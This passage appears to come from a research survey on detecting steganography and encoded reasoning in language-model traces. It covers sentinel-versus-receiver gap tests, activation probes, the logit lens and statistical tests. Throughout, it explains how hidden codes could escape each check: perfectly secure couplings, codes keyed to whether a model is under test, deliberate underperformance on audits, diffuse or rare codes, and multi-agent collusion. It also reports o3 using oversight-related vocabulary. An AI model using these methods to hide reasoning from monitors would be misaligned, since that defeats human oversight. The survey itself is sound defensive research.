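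Every code produced a clear gap, including the two that hid information in the meaning of the text, which neither paraphrase removed. This is the paper's strongest evidence for the method, because a test that depends on paraphrasing would have missed both codes.

About a third of the 52-point gap for headings came from the summaries' unfamiliar style rather than from hidden information. The summaries with this code were longer and more hesitant than those the sentinel had trained on, and it accepted nearly everyone regardless of their finances. When the researchers had the sentinel rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose from 48% to 65%, which would reduce the gap to about 35 points.

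The same remedy failed for the code with invented risks. The researchers found that these summaries also contained false concerns, such as a missing credit history, which misled the sentinel but which the receiver had learned to ignore. They argue that the larger gap is real. It does reflect an advantage for the receiver, but some of it comes from misinformation rather than a hidden message, much as a swapped trace can mislead a model with a wrong result.

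The gaps were negative after paraphrasing because the receivers had learned to rely on the code alone. Without it they could only guess, while the sentinel could still judge the applicants' finances. Heavy paraphrasing of the synonym code lowered the receiver's accuracy to 38%, which is below chance. With equal numbers of each nationality, a reader who reversed every decision would have been right 62% of the time. The paraphraser had apparently swapped some of the synonyms, leaving about 0.04 bits per summary in reversed form. This is a small amount of information, and it can't be detected from the gap of −32 points.

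The test conditions gave the method advantages that an auditor with a suspicious trace does not have. The researchers knew that the receiver understood the code, asked exactly the question the code answered, and trained the sentinel on summaries written without any code.

### What a zero gap can hide

Even perfect measurements would miss some hidden messages. Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite list of auditing tasks, some message produces no gap on any of them but does produce one on another task. Their proof uses an encrypted message unrelated to the listed tasks. Adding tasks can reduce the number of messages that escape detection but not eliminate them, so the researchers recommend a range of tasks based on specific threats.

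Another proof concerns missing context. Let $Y$ be the answer to the auditing task and $W$ some fact about the situation, each 0 or 1 with equal chance. The model encrypts

$$S = Y \oplus W,$$

which is 0 if the two are equal and 1 if they differ. Without $W$, even a receiver that decrypts $S$ learns nothing about $Y$, and the gap is zero. Once the receiver sees $W$, it knows $Y$ with certainty. If the sentinel can still only guess, the gap jumps to 50 points. For a language model, $W$ could be whether it is in a test or in real use, and an audit that leaves out this detail could find nothing.

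The gap also misses delayed effects. If a model reads a hidden instruction but acts on it only weeks later, its performance on today's auditing task won't change.

Anwar and colleagues also note a limitation. The definition requires the best score each reader could achieve, but an experimenter sees only the score each gets with a particular prompt. Underestimating the sentinel's best score produces a false gap, while underestimating the receiver's hides a real one. Fine-tuning both readers on the auditing task, or taking the best of several attempts, would reduce these errors.

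A receiver that recognises the audit could also deliberately do worse. The researchers think this is harder here than in ordinary tests, because a model that completely ignored its own trace would look suspicious. In the four-option example, the receiver would have to lower its probability from 0.8 to about 0.3, and it would need to know how well the sentinel does to choose that level. Keeping the sentinel's identity secret, or using several sentinels at once, makes this harder still. But the argument assumes that the auditor knows how much a normal model gains from its trace, and that gain is less clear for a new auditing task than for familiar maths problems.

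### Choosing the sentinel

A sentinel has to match the receiver in everything except the code. Let $L$ be what the receiver gains from the code, $s$ the share of this gain that the sentinel also gets, and $B$ the receiver's gain from the readable part of the text minus the sentinel's. If these contributions simply add up,

$$\Delta = (1-s)L + B.$$

With $L = 20$ points, $s = 0.75$ and $B = -5$, the gap is zero and the code goes unnoticed. With no code and $B = 15$, the auditor gets a false alarm. The experiments produced errors in both directions: $B$ was about −19 points for the small sentinel on GSM8K and about +17 for the sentinel that was given unfamiliar headings.

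For a frontier model, every available sentinel has a weakness. An earlier model from the same developer is usually less capable, and the two may share a code if the newer one learned to reason from the older one's traces. Another developer's model may be as capable but less familiar with the style of the traces, and some models refuse to read text that looks like a cipher. The base model has not had the reinforcement learning that might have produced a code, but it also lacks the ability that this training added.

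Anwar and colleagues suggest using several sentinels of different strengths. A gap that persists with the strongest sentinels is better evidence of a code than one that appears only with weak ones. A gap that disappears with stronger sentinels is harder to interpret, because they may have broken the code, shared it or understood the readable text better. They also suggest using people, or models that approximate human comprehension, as the sentinel. This would measure whether a trace contains something useful that people can't access, which matters most for oversight, although a person and a model rarely start from the same baseline.

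An auditor could estimate $B$ with human-written solutions to the same problems, since these contain neither model's hidden code. Any gap on them would come from differences in ability or style. To get a sentinel about as capable as the receiver, a developer could repeat the receiver's reinforcement learning with a different random seed. Sullivan and Koller's results with small Llama and Gemma models suggest that separate runs drift in different directions. At frontier scale, a second run would be very expensive and might not produce a different code.

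Apart from the sentinel, the test needs few resources, and it doesn't need a sample of innocent text for comparison, which is the main requirement of statistical tests. But Anwar and colleagues planted or trained every code they measured, mostly in open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, and they did not measure the gap on ordinary traces from a deployed model. A developer could do this with its own models, but outsiders can't do it with a closed model whose interface doesn't let them feed the model's own trace back to it.

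## Probes on activations

The steganographic gap depends on how well a model answers questions about a trace, but a model may use information that it can't report. A researcher with access to the model's internal state can look for that information there while the model reads the trace.

This state consists of activations, the numbers the network computes for each token at each layer. In Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, every layer produces 2,560 numbers per token. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a named quantity from these numbers. For example, *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) probes for whether a step in a maths problem adds, subtracts or multiplies. To train and test a probe, researchers collect traces for which they know the quantity, record the activations at a chosen layer and token, fit the classifier to some of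 the traces and score it on the rest. The two groups of traces should come from different questions, because activations within one trace are strongly correlated.

### From a probe's loss to bits

Let $M$ be the quantity, $R$ the activations and $q(M \mid R)$ the probability that the probe assigns to the true value. The probe's cross-entropy loss is its average surprise, $L = \mathbb{E}[-\log_2 q(M \mid R)]$. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, point out that this loss can't be smaller than the uncertainty that really remains, $H(M \mid R)$, since an imperfect probe only adds to it. Therefore

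$$I(M;R) = H(M) - H(M \mid R) \ge H(M) - L.$$

If a probe predicts a balanced yes-or-no quantity (1 bit of entropy) with a loss of 0.3 bits on held-out data, the activations contain at least 0.7 bits of information about it. Software often reports the loss in nats. A loss of 0.3 nats is 0.43 bits, which lowers the bound to 0.57 bits.

The bound depends on the probabilities a probe assigns as well as on its accuracy. A probe that is right 90% of the time and always assigns 90% to its guess has a loss of 0.47 bits, so the bound is 0.53 bits. If it is right equally often but always assigns 99.9%, its mistakes add so much loss that the total is almost exactly 1 bit and the bound is close to zero. The activations may be the same in both cases, so a bound of zero from one probe doesn't show that they lack the information.

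Pimentel and colleagues applied the formula to English parts of speech, which had an entropy of 3.61 bits per word. Their probe on BERT, an early Google language model, had a loss of 0.23 bits, so BERT's activations contained at least about 3.4 bits per word of information about part of speech.

### Why those bits may not be in the trace

The activations at a token in the trace depend on the question $X$ as well as the trace $C$ up to that point. They can't contain more information than these two texts together, so

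$$I(M;R) \le I(M;X,C) = I(M;X) + I(M;C \mid X).$$

If $M$ is a running total in a sum, the question determines it, so the first term on the right is the whole entropy of $M$ and the second is zero. A model could compute the total internally while it reads a row of dots, and a probe would find it in the activations. The trace might also state the total in plain words. Several controls help distinguish these cases from a hidden code.

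| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Probe the activations at the end of the question | The model already had the quantity before the trace |
| Train a classifier on the text alone | The ordinary wording reveals the quantity |
| Repeat the probe after paraphrasing | The information is in the meaning, not the wording |
| Train the probe on random labels | The probe has memorised its training data |
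| Edit the activations | The model has the information but doesn't use it |

*Conditional probing* (2021) combines the first two controls. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues train one probe on a baseline and another on the baseline plus the activations, then subtract the second probe's loss from the first's. If the baseline is the question plus the surface meaning of the trace, and the losses are 0.8 and 0.3 bits, the activations add about 0.5 bits of usable information.

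Unlike the bound for a single probe, this difference can be too high or too low, because each probe has its own error. In Basque, Pimentel and colleagues got a loss of 0.36 bits from BERT's activations and 0.29 bits from a simpler representation of each word without its context. Taken literally, these losses would mean that reading the whole sentence had removed information about the word. A weak baseline makes the difference too high, because it then includes information that was already in the ordinary text.

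A probe at the end of the question also misses anything the model works out during the trace. To check for this, an experimenter could replace the trace with fixed filler of the same length and probe again. The filler contains no information, so whatever the probe finds must come from the question. The experimenter could also give the model the trace without the question, so that any information in the activations must come from the trace. This only helps if the trace doesn't restate the question.

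If paraphrasing raises the probe's loss from 0.3 to 0.75 bits, roughly 0.45 bits depended on the wording. But an unfamiliar style can change the activations and make a probe trained only on original traces less accurate. The experimenter should therefore train a new probe on paraphrased traces before concluding that the information is gone.

### Random labels and memorisation

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained probes to predict it. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's label. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

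| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The larger probe was barely better at grammar but much better at memorising. Pimentel and colleagues object that this is no reason to prefer the simpler probe, because a lower loss on held-out data always gives a tighter bound. They are right about the bound, but how the probe gets its result matters when measuring hidden information. A probe that has memorised which words go with which value may be doing something a text classifier could do equally well. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) avoids having to choose between the simpler and larger probe by also counting the bits needed to describe the probe itself.

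Shuffled labels can also expose a flaw in the task. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) probed a reasoning model for the multiple-choice option it was about to mention. A probe trained on shuffled labels was right 42.6% of the time, rather than the third they had expected. Models tend to discuss options in order, so some options were more common at the positions they probed. Han and colleagues did not count this experiment as support for their main finding.

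### Reasoning in cipher, decoded from the inside

In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 to reason in Rot13 and answer in English. They then asked it 50 questions, one of which was to name the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born. To answer that question, the model had to identify the woman and then the state. It answered 72% of the questions correctly.

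One way to decode reasoning written in cipher is the logit lens, which applies the network's final output step to activations from an earlier layer to show which word they make most likely. It needs no training and no knowledge of the cipher. In one experiment on a model that reasoned in cipher, the most likely word in the later layers was often the English translation of the word the model was writing. The match was best around layer 58 of 80. One transcript decoded from this layer includes "figure out capital city state where US president 190 was born" and then mentions Roosevelt, New York and Albany.

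A small language model turned each of these transcripts into readable prose, and a larger one rated how closely the result matched the true reasoning on a scale from 0 to 10. The reconstructions scored best when Fang and Marks kept only the words that the logit lens gave with high confidence.

They also built a probe for each person and state from the model's activations after it read the name in plain English. Each probe's similarity to the activations in the enciphered trace peaked where the trace mentioned that name. The concept probes worked best around layer 20, so the best layer depends on the method.

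The word-by-word match is good evidence that the network still represented its enciphered reasoning in English. The scores for whole transcripts are harder to interpret because all 50 questions have the same form, and a capable model could guess much of the reasoning from the question alone. Fang and Marks compared their reconstructions with transcripts for other questions and with the raw cipher, but not with a plausible derivation that another model writes from the question without seeing any activations.

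The test conditions also favoured the method. Fang and Marks trained the model on enciphered copies of ordinary English reasoning, using light fine-tuning that probably left most of its internal representations intact. They acknowledge that a code developed during reinforcement learning may not correspond to English so neatly. The enciphered text was plainly unreadable, so the experiment did not test whether the logit lens would reveal a code hidden in ordinary-looking prose.

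### Probing for a hidden payload

In *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026) fine-tuned models with 8 and 70 billion parameters to take a four-letter secret from the prompt and hide it, as 32 binary digits, in answers that look normal. For the smaller models, they trained one linear probe per digit at each of four layers, using 1,000 answers with different secrets. At the final layer, the probes were right 95% to 100% of the time for most of the codes, compared with about 60% in the same models before fine-tuning.

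It is tempting to convert this accuracy directly into bits. If errors are symmetric, a probe that is right 95% of the time yields 0.71 bits per digit, or about 23 bits for all 32. But four random letters contain only 18.8 bits, so this can't be correct. The digits are not independent, and adding up the separate results counts some of the information twice. The right calculation subtracts the total loss from the entropy of the whole secret:

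$$18.8 - 32 \times 0.286 \approx 9.6 \text{ bits}.$$

At 60% accuracy, the total loss exceeds 18.8 bits and there is no useful bound.

Even the 9.6 bits are in the activations and may not be in the answer, because the model can read the secret in its prompt. In another experiment, Westphal and colleagues scrambled the payload so that nobody could recover the secret from the answer. A different type of probe that looked for the secret itself still found a stronger signal than in the original models in most cases, but the probes for individual digits did so in only three of eight cases. A probe can therefore reveal that a model is handling a secret without showing that a reader could extract it from the text. To measure what the text contained, the researchers decoded the answers with the key and recovered the whole secret from 9% to 78% of them, depending on the model, training and code.

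Westphal and colleagues report accuracies and similarities, while Fang and Marks report grades. No one appears to have published a probe result converted into bits of hidden information in a text.

### Answers settled before the trace states them

A model may also settle on an answer early and continue to write as if it were undecided. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes a probe for this that reads the activation at the last token before the reasoning starts. The probe takes the average activation for questions the model will answer with "yes", subtracts the average for "no", and checks how closely a new question's activation points in the direction of the difference. Any answer the probe finds must come from the question, because the model has not written any reasoning yet.

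Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, studied the traces of nine open models on seven sets of reasoning problems. After each step, they used the logit lens to read the probability of the correct answer and counted the model as committed if this exceeded 30%. They then checked whether the trace had already stated the answer. The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps on average, ranging from 4% for one model on planning puzzles to 92% for another on exam questions.

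In 58% of the mismatches Li and colleagues flagged, the probability had stopped changing while the trace went on. They interpret these steps as text written after the model had decided. But their definition requires only a mismatch and a stable probability, so it may also cover steps where the trace has stated the answer but the logit lens still gives it a low probability. Their interpretation has more support from a second experiment, where replacing the text of such steps lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance. A paraphrase test that checks only the answer would therefore miss anything hidden in these steps.

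Han and colleagues found that a probe for the answer may instead be detecting the next word. They gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several possible answers and probed it just before it first named a wrong one. In 96.6% of cases, the probe identified the answer the model was about to name. A second probe, trained to predict the final answer from the same activations, was right 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing. Probe accuracy for the final answer rose only shortly before the model wrote it, from 18% sixteen tokens earlier to 39% four tokens earlier and 86% one token earlier.

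Han and colleagues also found a case where the final answer was much easier to read from the activations than the next option the model would mention. This was true of Qwen3-8B on exam questions, even before the trace had named any option. When the model was going to be wrong, the probe predicted its wrong answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one only 11.5%, so the probe was not just solving the question itself. The model, problems, probe and positions all differed from the first experiment, and Han and colleagues could not tell which difference mattered.

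The same question arises for Fang and Marks's transcripts, because a model halfway through an enciphered word must represent that word to finish it. The transcripts may show the words the model is about to write but not the conclusion it plans to reach.

### Editing the activations

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so researchers also change the activations and see what happens. Li and colleagues did this with the direction $\hat d$ that corresponds to the answer:

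$$\tilde h = h - \alpha\,(h \cdot \hat d)\,\hat d.$$

In one model, this edit switched up to 55% of answers between right and wrong, measured on 20 problems at the most effective of four strengths. At $\alpha = 1$ the edit removes the answer's component, but at $\alpha = 10$ it reverses the component and makes it nine times as large. A large effect at high strength therefore shows that pushing the network away from an answer changes its output, but not that the network relied on that component. An edit that leaves the output unchanged is also inconclusive, because the network may store the same information elsewhere. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that removing a single direction doesn't test whether the model needs the information.

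Han and colleagues instead replaced the entire activation at one layer. Just before the model named one candidate, they inserted the activation from just before it named another. The model then named the other candidate 70% of the time, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases. The activation controlled the next name, but the model could still recover its original answer from the rest of the text.

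Researchers can also copy activations from a run with reasoning into one where the model answers immediately. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports that this recovered the answer for an average of 17% of activations from Llama 3.1 8B and 28% from Qwen 2.5 7B. Some activations therefore contain information the model can use. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment with paraphrased traces to find out whether that information came from the wording.

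### What a probe can miss

A probe needs labelled examples of the quantity it is trained to detect, so a probe for intermediate sums will not find a hidden note that the model may be under test. The logit lens needs no labels, but it shows only information that the network represents in a form close to ordinary words.

The information may also be at another layer or token. In Han and colleagues' puzzles, a probe for the next name was right 20% of the time at layer 16 (about what guessing would give) and 91% at layer 20. In Fang and Marks's experiment, the transcript from layer 40 was mostly gibberish, while the one from layer 58 was easy to follow. Testing many layers and tokens reduces the risk of missing the information but increases the chance of getting a high score by luck, so the final score should come from data that wasn't used to choose the layer and token.

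A simple probe cannot detect some codes. Suppose a hidden bit is 1 when exactly one of two features is present, and each feature is independently equally likely to be present or absent. Neither feature alone gives any information about the bit, so a linear probe can do no better than assign 50% to each value. Its loss is 1 bit and the bound is zero, even though the two features together determine the bit.

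A larger probe can learn this rule, but it won't always do so. In *Now You (Still) See Me*, Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026) trained five models to hide secrets in a way that neither a linear probe nor a small neural network detected. The complete secret was still recoverable from 58% to 79% of the answers. Both probes worked again when the researchers used prompts with a fixed template, which left the models less freedom in their wording. It may therefore help to test a suspect model on narrow, repetitive tasks as well as ordinary ones.

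Sometimes a probe fails to learn. In one of Han and colleagues' experiments, the loss of several probes stayed at about the level of random guessing even on their training data. The researchers did not treat this as evidence that the information was absent. To test how sensitive a working probe was, they added a known signal for the final answer to the activations. The probe recovered the answer 97.5% of the time with the signal at full strength, 31.7% at a tenth and 24.9% at a thirtieth, compared with 22.1% with no added signal. This gives a rough idea of how weak a signal the probe could detect, but a natural code might take a different form from the added signal.

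Outsiders can't probe a closed model, because its interface returns text and not activations. They could run an open model on the closed model's trace and probe the open model's activations. That would work only if the open model could already extract the hidden information, and a model that hasn't learned the code may represent only the surface meaning.

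## Statistical tests on the text alone

Outsiders who can't see a model's activations can run statistical tests on its text. They can look for any difference between suspect traces and traces without hidden information, or check whether some feature of the text changes with a value that the model might be storing. Neither test requires decoding the traces, but both need many of them.

### How many traces a comparison needs

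Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats detection as a choice between two hypotheses. Either a text comes from a distribution of innocent texts, $P_C$, or it comes from a distribution of texts with hidden messages, $P_S$. The security of a code depends on the relative entropy, or divergence, between the two:

$$D(P_C \,\|\, P_S) = \sum_x P_C(x)\log_2\frac{P_C(x)}{P_S(x)}.$$

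This is the average strength, in bits, of the evidence that a text contains no hidden message when it in fact contains none. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

A test that never raises a false alarm misses a hidden message with probability at least $2^{-e}$, where $e$ is the divergence in bits. Divergences add for independent traces, so after $n$ traces the miss rate is at least $2^{-ne}$. At 0.01 bits per trace, the miss rate can't fall to 5% until $n$ reaches $\log_2(20)/0.01$, or about 430.

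A code would have this divergence if, in one trace out of 145, the model wrote something that an innocent model never writes, and wrote normally in the rest. An auditor who flags only that oddity never raises a false alarm and has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once in 430 traces. This is the best detection Cachin's bound allows.

Most codes would be harder to detect because they only change how often a model does ordinary things. An innocent model could have written any of the texts, so an auditor who tolerates no false alarms can never flag anything. Accepting a 5% false alarm rate lowers the theoretical minimum to about 380 traces, but a realistic test for such a code would need roughly twice that.

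A text can hide a lot of information even when the divergence is low. Suppose a model without a code uses bullets for half its lists, and a model with a code uses bullets for one hidden value and numbers for the other. The second model then uses bullets as often as the first value occurs. The last column of the table gives Cachin's minimum for a test without false alarms, assuming that the lists are independent.

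| Lists with bullets | Hidden information per list | Divergence per list | Fewest lists for a 5% miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.47 bits | 0.74 bits | 6 |
| 60% | 0.97 bits | 0.029 bits | 147 |
| 55% | 0.99 bits | 0.007 bits | about 600 |
| 50% | 1 bit | 0 | no number is enough |

The code that hides the most is the one that this comparison can't detect at all.

### Codes with zero divergence

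A code is called perfectly secure when its divergence is zero, meaning that texts with hidden messages have exactly the same distribution as innocent texts. Wang and Moulin point out in *Perfectly Secure Steganography* that no statistical test can then reliably tell the two apart. Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022) prove which codes have this property in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*.

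In their setting, the sender first encrypts the message, so that it looks like a random string of bits $x$, and then chooses a text $c$ to represent it. A coupling is a joint distribution $\gamma$ of strings and texts that satisfies

$$\sum_c \gamma(x,c) = P(x), \qquad \sum_x \gamma(x,c) = P_C(c).$$

The theorem states that a code is perfectly secure if and only if it chooses texts according to a coupling. The important condition is the second equation, which requires that, averaged over all the encrypted messages, every text appears exactly as often as it does in innocent writing. The bullets in the last row of the table meet this condition because the two hidden values are equally common and so are the two styles.

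Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested such a code on text from GPT-2. They measured a divergence no larger than the computer's rounding error, while three earlier methods had divergences many orders of magnitude larger. They suggest that statistical detection may have little value under Cachin's assumptions.

Those assumptions are demanding, however. The sender and receiver must share a secret key, and the sender must control the random draw that selects the text. The sender must also know the exact distribution of innocent text, and the text must reach the receiver unaltered. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues acknowledge that the last two conditions are often unrealistic.

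A model that writes notes to itself easily meets some of these conditions. It reads its own trace unaltered, unless a paraphraser rewrites it first. It also computes the probabilities of its next words, so it is better placed than most senders to imitate its normal writing. But if training has changed those probabilities, the model has no separate record of how it used to write.

The key is more difficult. The same network writes and reads the text, so a private convention stored in its weights could serve as a key that doesn't appear in the text. But an auditor who knows the results can notice a fixed convention, such as always using bullets when a result is even. To prevent this, the model would need a new key for each trace, perhaps computed from the wording of the question, and would have to encrypt and decrypt internally while it reasoned. Most of the models that Schulz and colleagues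 prompted could not keep even a simple hidden record for long.

The other obstacle is that the model doesn't control the random draw. It only assigns probabilities to the next token, and separate software then draws one using random numbers that the model has no access to. To reliably write a bullet, the model has to make the bullet almost certain. An auditor may be able to detect this by asking the same question 20 times. A model with the code would use the same list style whenever it got the same result, while a model without the code that varies its list style would use bullets in some answers and numbers in others.

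A model with an ordinary sampler and a simple code therefore seems unable to achieve perfect security. If a model did achieve it, a test based on behaviour, such as Anwar and colleagues' comparison of two readers, could still detect the hidden information.

### No reasoning known to be innocent

A model can avoid detection without perfect security if nobody knows what its innocent traces look like. Anwar and colleagues point out that the usual method is circular, because an auditor needs a sample of innocent traces to tell which traces contain code, but can't collect that sample without already knowing which traces contain none.

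Another model's traces make a poor baseline because normal style varies so much between models. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that 0.55% of the reasoning tokens of GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI coding model, were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. These figures are from OpenAI's system card, as quoted in a comment on *The unintelligibility is ours*, a 2026 forum post. At those rates, 2,000 reasoning tokens would include an average of 11 non-Latin tokens for GPT-5.3-Codex and about a third of one for GPT-5. An auditor who used GPT-5 as the baseline would soon flag the newer model, even though Apollo found that the foreign words often made sense in context.

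Using human writing as the baseline has a similar problem. Sullivan and Koller measure language drift with Cachin's divergence, but compare the model's text with human language instead of innocent text. They say the human distribution is intractable to compute, so they use it only in proofs. Even if someone could compute it, a large divergence wouldn't prove that a model is hiding information, because a model can write very differently from people for other reasons.

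Unusual text may also be more human than it looks. *The unintelligibility is ours* examines traces in which DeepSeek V3.2, an open Chinese model, shortened animal names and dropped verbs and spaces. The shorthand didn't save tokens. "Dog" is one token and the model's abbreviation "Dg" is two, and restoring the full words in a 92-token passage reduced it to 89. This is evidence against the shorthand being the start of a compressed private language, which DeepSeek's training could encourage because it penalises long reasoning. In one Chinese phrase, the model also wrote a wrong character that sounded like the right one, a typical mistake by someone typing on a phonetic keyboard. Both details suggest that the model was imitating people's hasty notes.

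### The odd vocabulary of o3

The word choices of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, are harder to explain. Schoen and colleagues (2025) compared word frequencies in its traces with those in general web text and found extreme outliers. The traces contain words such as "disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadow" where they make little sense, sometimes several times in a row. According to the discussion under a forum post, "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often as on the web. Anwar and colleagues reproduce one of these passages and leave open whether it is harmless or an attempt at encoded reasoning.

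The odd words were more common in answers to difficult science questions than in tests for scheming. Since the model had less to conceal in a science question, this is some evidence against a code for concealing bad intentions, but not against a code that helps the model solve problems.

Several innocent explanations are possible. The simplest is language drift during reinforcement learning, which Sullivan and Koller also saw in small models. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* suggests more specifically that if traces with a certain phrase happen to earn high rewards, training can reinforce the phrase along with whatever earned the reward, and the phrase can remain despite serving no purpose.

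Safety training may also be responsible. In the discussion, a contributor to the 2025 study writes that the extreme repetitions came almost entirely from OpenAI's later safety training, which included fine-tuning on the text of the traces. The traces were already hard to follow before that stage, but mainly because words had changed meaning. The post's author thinks bugs in OpenAI's training caused the repetitions and expects better methods to remove them. Nostalgebraist adds that models from other developers, some more capable than o3, write far more legibly. The contributor replies that outsiders don't know whether those developers trained their models to write legibly, so this comparison can't show what happens without such training.

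The repetitions are probably not a code, because they appeared so late. The shifts in meaning are more interesting, but the comparison with web text did little to reveal them. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), published on OpenAI's research blog, examines the part of o3's training that came before safety training. The model rarely used the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" early on, but later used them more often, and increasingly to mean whoever or whatever might be overseeing or grading it. Spotting these words took extensive manual review, unlike spotting words such as "disclaim". The model also used "Redwood", apparently after Redwood Research, for many different things related to deception, evaluation or alignment.

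These changes are mild, and a careful reader can usually infer the new meaning from context. But they show that a word-frequency test can be most sensitive to the least important words. An auditor has to check what a word's use depends on to find out whether it carries information.

### Testing whether wording follows a value

Suppose an auditor suspects that a model uses the style of its next list to record whether an intermediate result is even or odd. The auditor collects 100 traces, 50 with even results and 50 with odd ones. The model used bullets after 32 of the even results and 20 of the odd ones.

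A permutation test estimates how easily such a difference could arise by chance. The auditor shuffles the labels "even" and "odd" among the traces, measures the difference again and repeats this thousands of times. If $b$ of $K$ shuffles give a difference at least as large as the real one, then

$$p = \frac{b+1}{K+1}.$$

Here $p$ is about 0.03, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 3% of the time. The main advantage of this test is that the shuffled traces replace the missing sample of text without hidden information.

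The test is valid only if nothing else links the value to the style. For example, harder problems might have more odd results and also need longer answers with more numbered steps. Shuffling would break this link too, and the auditor would mistake it for a code. To avoid this, the auditor can write pairs of nearly identical problems, changing one number so that the result becomes odd instead of even, and give the model one problem from each pair at random. Any systematic difference in style must then come from the change in the problem.

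A real link between a feature of the text and a value isn't necessarily hidden information. For example, a model might write "split this in half" only after even results, and any reader would understand why. The auditor has to leave out such features or check that an ordinary reader can't infer the value from them. The test also doesn't show that the model uses the feature later. Showing that requires changing the trace, as Schulz and colleagues did when they replaced stored values.

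### Many features and inflated bits

An auditor who doesn't know where a code might be will test many features, such as punctuation, synonyms, sentence length and paragraph openings. With 1,000 features and a threshold of 5%, about 50 will appear significant by chance. The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of features, which gives 0.00005. The auditor would then need at least 19,999 shuffles, because $p$ can't be smaller than $1/(K+1)$ with $K$ shuffles.

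Another correction often needs far fewer shuffles. In each shuffle, the auditor measures all 1,000 features and records only the strongest link. A feature counts as a discovery if its link in the real data is stronger than 95% of these maxima. This method also accounts for features that tend to occur together, which the simple correction treats as separate chances of a false alarm.

It is natural to express the strength of a link as mutual information, but estimates from small samples are too high. Imagine a value with 16 possibilities and a feature with 16 variants, such as the opening word of the next paragraph. A table of all combinations has 256 cells, so 1,000 traces put only about four in each. Some cells will contain more and others fewer by chance, and the formula for mutual information counts this unevenness as a link. For a table with $r$ rows and $c$ columns and $N$ traces, the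 average error when the true value is zero is roughly

$$\frac{(r-1)(c-1)}{2N\ln 2} \text{ bits}.$$

For the 16 by 16 table, the error is 0.16 bits. An auditor who found 0.16 bits at each of 100 places in the traces and added them up would report 16 hidden bits in text that contains none. With 10,000 traces, the error at each place falls to 0.016 bits.

Shuffling solves most of this problem too, because estimates from the shuffled tables have the same upward bias. The auditor can subtract the average of those estimates from the raw estimate. In the list example, the raw estimate is 0.042 bits per list and the bias is about 0.007, which leaves about 0.035.

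### Applications to real traces

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used such a test to look for stored values in ordinary reasoning traces. Tailor and colleagues' control search came close, but they had told their models to hide something.

The closest proposal concerns several models rather than one. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) describes a detector for secret coordination between AI agents from different companies, for example to rig an auction. The detector estimates the mutual information between what an agent writes and who wins, and runs a permutation test that shuffles the agents' identities. It also uses word frequencies, timing and patterns in the agents' tool use.

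Because the estimates of mutual information are biased, Ghanem compares them with estimates from control runs without collusion, setting the alarm threshold so that only 1% or 0.1% of those runs should exceed it. This works in an experiment where the researcher decides which agents collude, but there are no such control runs for a reasoning model with an unknown history. The paper's results are also placeholders, so there is no evidence yet of how well the detector works.

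Jose's *Reasoning models sometimes output illegible chains of thought*, which covers 14 models, includes a much cruder test of the same kind on real traces. When Jose sampled many answers to the same questions, there was no real correlation between how illegible the reasoning was and how well the model did. This is weak evidence against the idea that illegible passages contain especially effective reasoning. But legibility is a single broad feature, and Jose compared it with performance rather than with a value the model might be storing. A code that a model uses equally in right and wrong answers would not affect the correlation.

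### Codes that these tests miss

A model can spread a hidden value across so many features of the text that no single feature reveals it. Suppose a hidden bit shifts 1,000 choices between synonyms, so that the first synonym in each pair appears 52% of the time when the bit is 1 and 48% when it is 0. A reader who knows the code can count the choices in one trace and get the bit right about 90% of the time. An auditor who tests each choice separately, with a Bonferroni correction for 1,000 tests, needs nearly 800 traces for an 80% chance of detecting even one of the shifts. A classifier that combines all the choices might need fewer traces, but it would have to learn many small effects from them.

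Codes that combine features are harder to detect. If a value depends on three features together, testing them one by one can miss it for the same reason that a linear probe can, and testing every group of three means 19,600 groups for just 50 features. A code can also change with the context. If bullets mean "even" in algebra and "odd" in geometry, the two correlations cancel out when the auditor pools the traces.

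The auditor also has to guess which feature the model uses, what value it stores and where it stores that value. A test of punctuation will miss a code in the choice of examples, and a test that looks for each value in its expected place can miss shifted records like those that Schulz and colleagues saw.

Small samples make real links easy to miss. If a model uses bullets after 60% of even results and 40% of odd ones, a test on 100 traces at the 5% threshold will detect the link only about half the time. If the auditor tests 100 features and uses the simple correction, that chance falls to about 7%. Traces on similar questions may not be independent either, so the effective sample can be smaller than the number of traces.

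A model that rarely uses its code is also hard to catch. If the code appears in one trace out of 1,000, an auditor who would recognise it on sight still needs to read about 3,000 traces for a 95% chance of seeing it. Ghanem warns of a related way to evade detection, where agents spread a message over several sessions. Current detectors mostly miss such messages, and a model could do something similar if it can read its earlier notes in later tasks.
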